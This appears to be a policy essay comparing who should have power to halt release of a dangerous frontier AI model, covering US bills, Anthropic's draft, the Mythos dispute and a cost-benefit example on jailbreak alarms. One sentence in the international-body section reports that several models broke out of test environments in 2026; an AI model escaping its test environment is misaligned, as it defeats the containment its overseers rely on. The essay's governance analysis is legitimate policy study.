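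A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the government test AI models through a Department of Energy program, which would be mandatory for developers of sufficiently large models, according to Biometric Update. Under the text in the U.S. Senate, nobody could deploy such a model without taking part in the program and handing over information, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. A developer whose model did badly in the tests could apparently still release it, unless Congress later turned the program into a licensing system.

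| Law or proposal | Who first judges the danger | Government's role | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer | Reviews the judgment | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Receives reports, can sue over broken promises | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Developer | Receives reports, can seek penalties | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, then a licensed evaluator | Licenses evaluators, judges emergencies | Commerce secretary |
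| Anthropic's draft | Developer, then a self-certified evaluator | Brings the case | Federal court |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department tests alongside the developer | Tests the model | Only if the developer doesn't comply |

### Seven possible decision-makers

The table below compares the candidates by what they want, what they can see, how quickly they can act and who can remove them. The times are rough guesses.

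| Candidate | Aims | Information | Speed | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Safety, but also revenue and a lead over rivals | Nearly everything | Hours | Board |
| Safety officer | Depends on the person chosen | Nearly everything | Hours | Usually the chief executive |
| Board or trust | The company's mission, its profits or both | Mostly what managers provide | Days or weeks | Shareholders, founders or fellow members |
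| Private evaluator | Fees and a good reputation | Company records, if the law requires access | Days to months | The client or the licensing agency |
| Government agency | Public safety, avoiding blame, the president's priorities | Whatever it can demand and understand | Days | President |
| Court | Applying the law | What the two sides present | Days in an emergency, otherwise months | Congress, by impeachment |
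| International body | Whatever its members agree on | What members let it inspect | Months or years | Member states |

Leaving the decision to the chief executive has sometimes worked. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too powerful for general release, which was a first, according to Forrest, a partner at the law firm Paul, Weiss. No outsider knew the model well enough to make that decision so early. Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* quotes an objection that requiring approval in advance would slow releases, keep out new companies and concentrate power in regulators. But a chief executive who withholds a model gives up revenue, and most of the people a bad release might hurt have no say in whether the chief executive keeps the job.

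A safety officer can know as much as the chief executive and be chosen for caution. Stelling and colleagues treat the lack of such officers as a serious gap, since other dangerous industries use them to resist commercial pressure. Because the chief executive can put pressure on the officer, American rules require the chief risk officer of a very large bank to report to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive. This doesn't help if the post is empty, as it was at Silicon Valley Bank for about eight months in 2022, the year before the bank collapsed.

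A board's objections carry weight because it can dismiss the chief executive. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic both trusted boards that had unusual duties or were chosen in unusual ways. Directors can weigh a danger against the company's purpose, which a technical expert has no special authority to do. However, they serve part-time and rely on managers to tell them when something is wrong. A revolt by staff and investors can also undo their decision, as happened at OpenAI in 2023.

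Private evaluators appeal to people who want outside scrutiny but doubt that a government can hire enough experts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019 that governments license private regulators of AI. An evaluator with several clients could notice when one company's precautions fall behind the others'. But an evaluator's independence is doubtful as long as the developer chooses and pays it. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors suggests that assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund would help, but neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft does this.

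An agency can demand evidence from every developer and stop a model if its maker refuses to provide it. Elected politicians are accountable for the agency's actions, at least in principle. But the people who run it may base their decisions on reasons other than safety. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow the military all lawful uses of its models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes some officials phasing out Anthropic's models while others worked to give agencies more access to them. Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* argues that the June order was worse than ordinary red tape because it rested on the unexplained concerns of a few officials. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably couldn't protect an agency's leaders from dismissal, and the commerce secretary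 never had such protection.

Judges are independent, have to give reasons, and can restrain a government that is punishing a company for something other than the danger of its model. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* recounts that Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Defense Department on 26 March 2026. Judges are less well suited to deciding whether a jailbreak could lead to a catastrophe, because they can't investigate, rarely see such cases and, under Anthropic's draft, couldn't defer to anyone who understands them better.

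Only an international body could properly address the concern that a careful company's pause helps its careless rivals abroad. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In 2026, after several models broke out of test environments, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* discusses how to reach an agreement. The United States and China would both have to accept inspections, and both would probably insist on a veto. Such a body could perhaps set common limits, but it would be too slow to decide what to do about a newly discovered jailbreak.

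### The jailbreak under two different laws

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force during the dispute over Mythos 5, Lutnick would still have made the decision, but he would have had to state a preliminary basis for it, describe the danger and list the conditions for lifting the order. He would also have had to give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, unless he explained in writing why there was no time. The order could have covered only the vulnerable route into the model. It would have lapsed by 27 July unless he replaced it with a final order.

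Anthropic's defence would have had mixed success. The bill doesn't count information that is already public, so it would have helped that the vulnerabilities were known. It would probably have helped less that rivals' models could find them too, because the exclusion requires a source other than an AI model of this general kind. Anthropic could also have argued that a narrow jailbreak didn't threaten 50 lives or $1 billion, but the secretary would have ruled on that challenge to his own order before any court did. The bill requires its procedure only for federal restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, so he might also have avoided it by claiming that his concern was Chinese access.

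Under Anthropic's draft, both models would have stayed available while Commerce went to court. The department would have had to present the detailed evidence that Anthropic says it never received, and a judge would have weighed that evidence against the disruption to customers. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claimed, the petition would probably have failed, and customers would have avoided the 18-day loss of access. But if it was serious, attackers could have used it throughout the hearing.

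The better arrangement depends on how often such alarms are true. Suppose an 18-day shutdown costs $1 billion and leaving a truly dangerous model available for that time does $20 billion of harm. Stopping the model first is then worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 5 per cent chance of being true. A judge who required the danger to be more likely than not would leave the model running at a 30 per cent chance of danger, accepting $6 billion of expected harm to save $1 billion. But if a rival can set off the alarm with a weak report, the chance may be only 2 per cent, and a secretary who acts on every report will do more harm than good.
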